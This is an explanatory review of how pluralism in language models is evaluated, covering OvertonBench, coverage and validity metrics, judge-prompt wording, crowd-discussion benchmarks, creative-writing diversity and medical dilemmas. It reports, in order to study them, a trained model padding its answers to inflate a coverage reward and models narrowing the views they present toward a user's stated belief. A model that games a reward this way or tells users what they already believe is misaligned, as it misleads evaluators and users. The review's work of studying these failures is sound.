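A system can cover more views just by listing more of them, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want evaluators to report *validity* alongside *coverage*. If H is the set of views that people support and O is the set of views in the answer:

coverage = |O ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |O ∩ H| / |O|

An answer that lists the city's three real positions and seven invented ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.3. Paraphrases of one position should count only once.

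Distributional scores also need a second check, for answers the system never gives. Suppose people choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a system gives them in shares of 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the system never gives the third answer, which 10% of people chose.

Wu and Bodhwani also require evaluators to name the population that defines success, because a good match overall can hide large errors within groups. In their example, two equally sized groups choose between options A and B, and a model answers on behalf of each.

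| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers that prefer A | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The total variation distance is 0 overall and 0.6 within each group. This hypothetical example shows that a distribution of answers can match a national survey without matching any group in it.

Steering tests have a similar weakness, since an answer can change a lot without getting closer to the group's real opinion. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. A model supports it 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member of that group. The model moved in the right direction but overshot, so its distance from the group's real opinion rose from 0.10 to 0.35. Evaluators who only checked whether the answers changed would count this stereotype as a success. Wu and Bodhwani recommend subtracting the distance after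 steering from the distance before it, which here gives −0.25.

In 29 of the 70 reviewed works on pluralism and related topics, the researchers pursued one of the three targets and named a human population. Only four of the 29 concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those four defined the reasonable views separately for a country or subgroup.

### How OvertonBench counts views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OvertonBench, which measures coverage by asking the people who hold each view. Its 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of its 60 questions, 15 are about politics and 45 are about values in everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

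Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. They did three things per question:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

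An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. A model's answer covers a view if the group rates it at least 4 on average. The model's score is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it.

For example, the algorithm found six views on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only these two views, so it scored 2/6, or 0.33. Its weighted score was about 0.66, because about two thirds of participants held one of the two views. The other seven models covered none of the six views.

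After Poole-Dayan and colleagues adjusted the scores for question difficulty, the eight models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma differed significantly from the average, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of differences among the other seven. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score is 0.687, so even the combined answers missed almost a third of the views.

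The ranking also depended on the topic. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 came last. On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini came second to last. DeepSeek V3 led overall because three quarters of the questions were not about politics.

The groups seem to reflect real differences. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But some groups are tiny. On diversity programs, the only view that Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered was held by one participant out of about 60 (1.7%). In the unweighted score, that person's rating counted as much as the average rating of a large group.

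A view's coverage also depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered it from 4 to values between 3.6 and 3.9, the new model rankings had a median correlation of 0.64 (Kendall's tau) with the original, which means that about 18% of model pairs changed order. The top three models stayed the same.

### Neutrality and the automated version

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Across seven models and the 15 political questions, models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41). The researchers suggest that an answer can seem neutral because it is generic and leaves out minority views. This is plausible, but seven models are very weak evidence for it. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the correlation runs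 from about −0.89 to 0.50.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested an automated version. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro what a participant had written and the participant's ratings of seven answers, and had it predict the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when the prediction was the average of those seven ratings.

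They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores, averaged over eight comparisons, one for each model. In each, predictions replaced the human ratings of only one model, while the other seven kept theirs. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The automated version may still help a developer discard weak candidates, but it is not accurate enough to rank several new models at once.

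That limits what one can conclude from its scores for newer models. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro came last of eleven models with 0.188.

### What the rating question rewards

Participants rated whether an answer represented *their* perspective, not whether it included their perspective among others. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) noticed this difference when they trained models to present several views in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They argue that the benchmark's original judge prompt often favors an answer that takes one side. They therefore reworded the prompt to tell the judge to check whether an answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's view, and not to penalize the answer just for including others.

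The wording can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the participants support a policy and half oppose it.

| | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating | Views covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer, original wording | 5 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Two-sided answer, original wording | 3 | 3 | 0 of 2 |
| One-sided answer, new wording | 5 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Two-sided answer, new wording | 5 | 5 | 2 of 2 |

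These ratings are invented, but they would explain why seven models covered no view on gun control, not even the one that 61% of participants held. They might also explain why an imaginary system that covered only the most common view on each question would outscore every real model except DeepSeek V3, with a weighted score of 0.524. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest instead that large groups give more varied ratings. If balanced answers do tend to get a 3 from everyone, a perfect score may be impossible under the original wording, and 0.39 makes the models look worse than they are.

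Fu and colleagues call their version an adjusted setting, not a replacement. Because they report scores only under the new wording, the size of its effect is unknown. The human participants answered the original question, so their ratings can't validate a judge that answers the new one. The new wording is also easier to satisfy, since an answer could state a view clearly and then dismiss it unfairly. It might be better to ask people who hold a view whether the answer states it fairly, whatever else the answer contains.

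### Longer answers

A longer answer has room for more views, so a coverage score can reward length. Fu and colleagues saw this in training, where their reward depended mainly on how many reference views an answer matched. Without a reward for keeping the views distinct, one model's answers kept getting longer, which the researchers interpret as padding to raise coverage. Adding a small reward for distinct views stopped the growth and left coverage almost unchanged.

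Their results suggest that an answer doesn't need to be long to cover perspectives well. On the reworded benchmark, a trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.424 with summaries of about 350 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters and a prompt that asked for multiple perspectives, scored 0.421 with answers of about 900 tokens. However, the 350-token figure excludes a list of perspectives that the trained model writes before its summary.

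A very long answer can consist entirely of views that people hold, so checking validity alone does not correct for length. Giving every system the same word limit, or reporting coverage at several lengths, would make the comparison fairer. The limit should match the intended use, since a user who asks a quick question may be worse off with nine views than with three.

### When the user's opinion is known

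*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference views from online discussions instead of a survey. Its method, PLURALEVAL, splits people's comments into single claims and groups claims that express the same opinion. A judge model then checks which of these opinions a system's response covers. The paper's dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts.

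The main finding is that models covered fewer of the crowd's opinions once the user revealed a belief, even though the prompt asked for a number of different opinions. Revealing the belief also made the models worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one test, the share of pairs in which GPT-4.1 correctly chose the more popular opinion fell from 77.4% to 71.2%.

A benchmark whose questions all lack context would miss this loss. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains how a distributional test can miss it too. Suppose half of a system's users support a policy and half oppose it, and the system agrees with each of them. Its answers match the split in users' opinions perfectly, but no user reads the other side. Evaluators therefore need to test questions with and without a stated user opinion.

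The scores depend on the judge's ability to match opinions. In their replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 pairs, and that it mostly erred by matching opinions that were related but different. If the judge had matched half of the pairs and made only errors of this kind, 40% of its matches would be wrong. Mundada and colleagues argue that such leniency affects all models, so comparisons between models still hold. But this is true only if the judge is equally lenient with each model, and a model that writes vague opinions probably benefits more than one that writes precise ones.

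*PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested models on a benchmark built from online debates. The models often overestimated the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions, where a writer grants an opposing point before rejecting it. A model judge that makes these mistakes could credit an answer with a view that the answer mentions only to reject.

### The range of human writing

In creative writing, people's answers differ in plot, style and character as well as in opinion, and nobody could list every possibility in advance. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) therefore compare texts by their embeddings. They count a human text as covered if at least one model text lies within a set distance of it. They also measure the share of model texts within that distance of some human text, which is a form of validity.

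Unlike OvertonBench, they also measure, for comparison, how well a second, equally large sample of human texts covers the first. The table gives averages for five open models, each at two levels of randomness.

| | Unusual uses for objects | Lists of unrelated words | Harry Potter fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts covered by a model | 35% | 39% | 47% |
| Human texts covered by other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
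| Model texts close to a human text | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| New human texts close to a human text | 90% | 93% | 90% |

The models nearly always wrote something a person might have written, but they covered about half as much of the range of human texts as other people did. Their coverage was worst for human texts that were unlike most others. In the fan fiction, the passages they missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books and fragmentary prose. More randomness raised coverage of the unusual uses from 21% to 50%, while the share of model texts close to a human text fell from 97% to 92%.

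This fits the convergence that Jiang and colleagues described in *Artificial Hivemind*, but it compares one model with many people. A single author who wrote a thousand stories would also cover only part of the human range. The narrowness matters much more when many readers get their stories from the same model than when one user wants one good story. The models were also fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), so the gap may differ in size for the best current systems.

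A model's writing can also match people's in coverage but not in frequency, so *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports the two separately for book reviews. A model might mention every perspective that human reviewers take and still give one of them far too often.

### When somebody has to decide

A survey of views is little use to a person who needs a decision. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) examines such decisions using 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Each case has two medically reasonable options, and either one sacrifices some value. Twenty-five physicians chose once per case, and 12 models chose ten times per case.

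The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models failed to meet the distributional target because their recommendations hardly varied. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent where physicians were more divided.

That target may not suit a medical system, because a system that reproduced a 60–40 split would recommend different treatments to identical patients by chance. A single physician asked ten times might be just as consistent as the models. But patients see many physicians with different priorities, while one widely used model would apply the same priorities to everyone, as Chandak and colleagues warn.

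They therefore also estimate those priorities. Two physicians reviewed each case, including labels for whether each option promotes or violates autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. If p is the share of times a decision-maker chooses the first option, and Δ(v) is how much better that option serves value v than the second does, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w(v) · Δ(v)

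The fitted weights w(v) show which values the decision-maker tends to favor. Most of the models had priorities within the physicians' range. This test is fairly easy to pass, because estimates based on one physician's 50 choices are noisy, and noise widens the range. The labels are also uncertain, since physicians who relabelled the cases agreed with the original labels 70% of the time.

This approach suits decisions better than a coverage score. The evaluator accepts either option in any one case and looks for a one-sided pattern across many cases. The evaluator could separately check whether each recommendation states what would be lost by choosing that option.

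### Who decides which views are reasonable

Every coverage score depends on which views are included in the set. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers, and then removing the unreasonable ones with a further poll, a minimum level of support or a top-down rule. OvertonBench skips the removal step, so any view that its grouping algorithm separates from the rest enters the set, even if only one participant holds it.

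Requiring a minimum level of support would remove such cases, but it would also remove the views of small minorities, which a pluralistic evaluation is partly meant to protect. Experts could instead judge each view on its merits, but the result would depend on who chose the experts. Every procedure involves a value judgment, but evaluators can at least publish their rule and show how the scores change under a different one.

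The choice of people matters as much as the rule. OvertonBench's participants all live in the United States, and a sample from another country might well differ on whether children should look after their elderly parents. The views in PLURALEVAL come from Reddit users, who are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues accept that their results apply to that platform.

### False balance

*False balance* means presenting a well-established fact and its denial as two equally reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined set of reasonable answers can encourage it. Their definition could still allow some false balance, because an answer can count as reasonable if significant parts of the population agree with it. They limit the definition to questions without an established correct answer, but many real questions combine facts and values.

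Suppose a user asks whether the state should require parents to vaccinate their children. A good answer can present several positions on whether the state may override parents, since that is a question of values. The answer may also address whether vaccines cause autism, which is a question of fact. They do not, however many people believe otherwise. An evaluator should score the two parts separately, checking how well the answer covers the different positions on values and comparing its factual claims with an answer key.

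This separation is difficult when the people who hold a view rate the answers. A parent who opposes the requirement because of the autism claim may rate an answer poorly if it explains the case for parental choice but corrects the claim. Under OvertonBench's rule, a system could gain coverage by repeating the error. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing questions that call for value judgments, but their list also includes whether social media harms young people. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that answers should state how much support or certainty each view has, but note that language models are bad at this.

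Systems also make the opposite mistake of presenting a disputed claim as settled. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from the database Wikidata. The answers depend on which sources or authorities one recognizes. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting the models reason first did more harm than good. Because such claims exist, a rule that factual questions always have one answer would also be wrong.

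### A reference set in place of a reference answer

A set of reference views is much fairer than a single reference answer, but it can still lead the evaluator to assume that each question has one correct list of views. A system that gives a reasonable view missing from the list earns no coverage for it and loses validity, as if it had made the view up. With 60 participants per question, a view held by 2% of the population has about a 30% chance of being absent from the sample. In the study by Yang and colleagues, between 7% and 10% of new human texts fell outside the range of earlier human texts written for the same tasks.

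Scoring against the list also assumes one correct way to divide opinions. If the algorithm had split the 61% who want stricter gun laws into two groups, and both had felt represented by o4-mini's answer, the answer would have covered three of seven views instead of two of six. Its score would have risen from 0.33 to 0.43 even though neither the answer nor anyone's opinion had changed. The score weighted by prevalence would have stayed at 0.66, but that weighting makes small minorities count for little, so neither score is best for every purpose.

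These assumptions are easier to test than the original one. Evaluators can recruit a second sample of people, rebuild the list, and check whether the same views appear and the systems rank in the same order. They can also have people review views that a system offered but the list lacks, and add the reasonable ones instead of just deducting points for being different.
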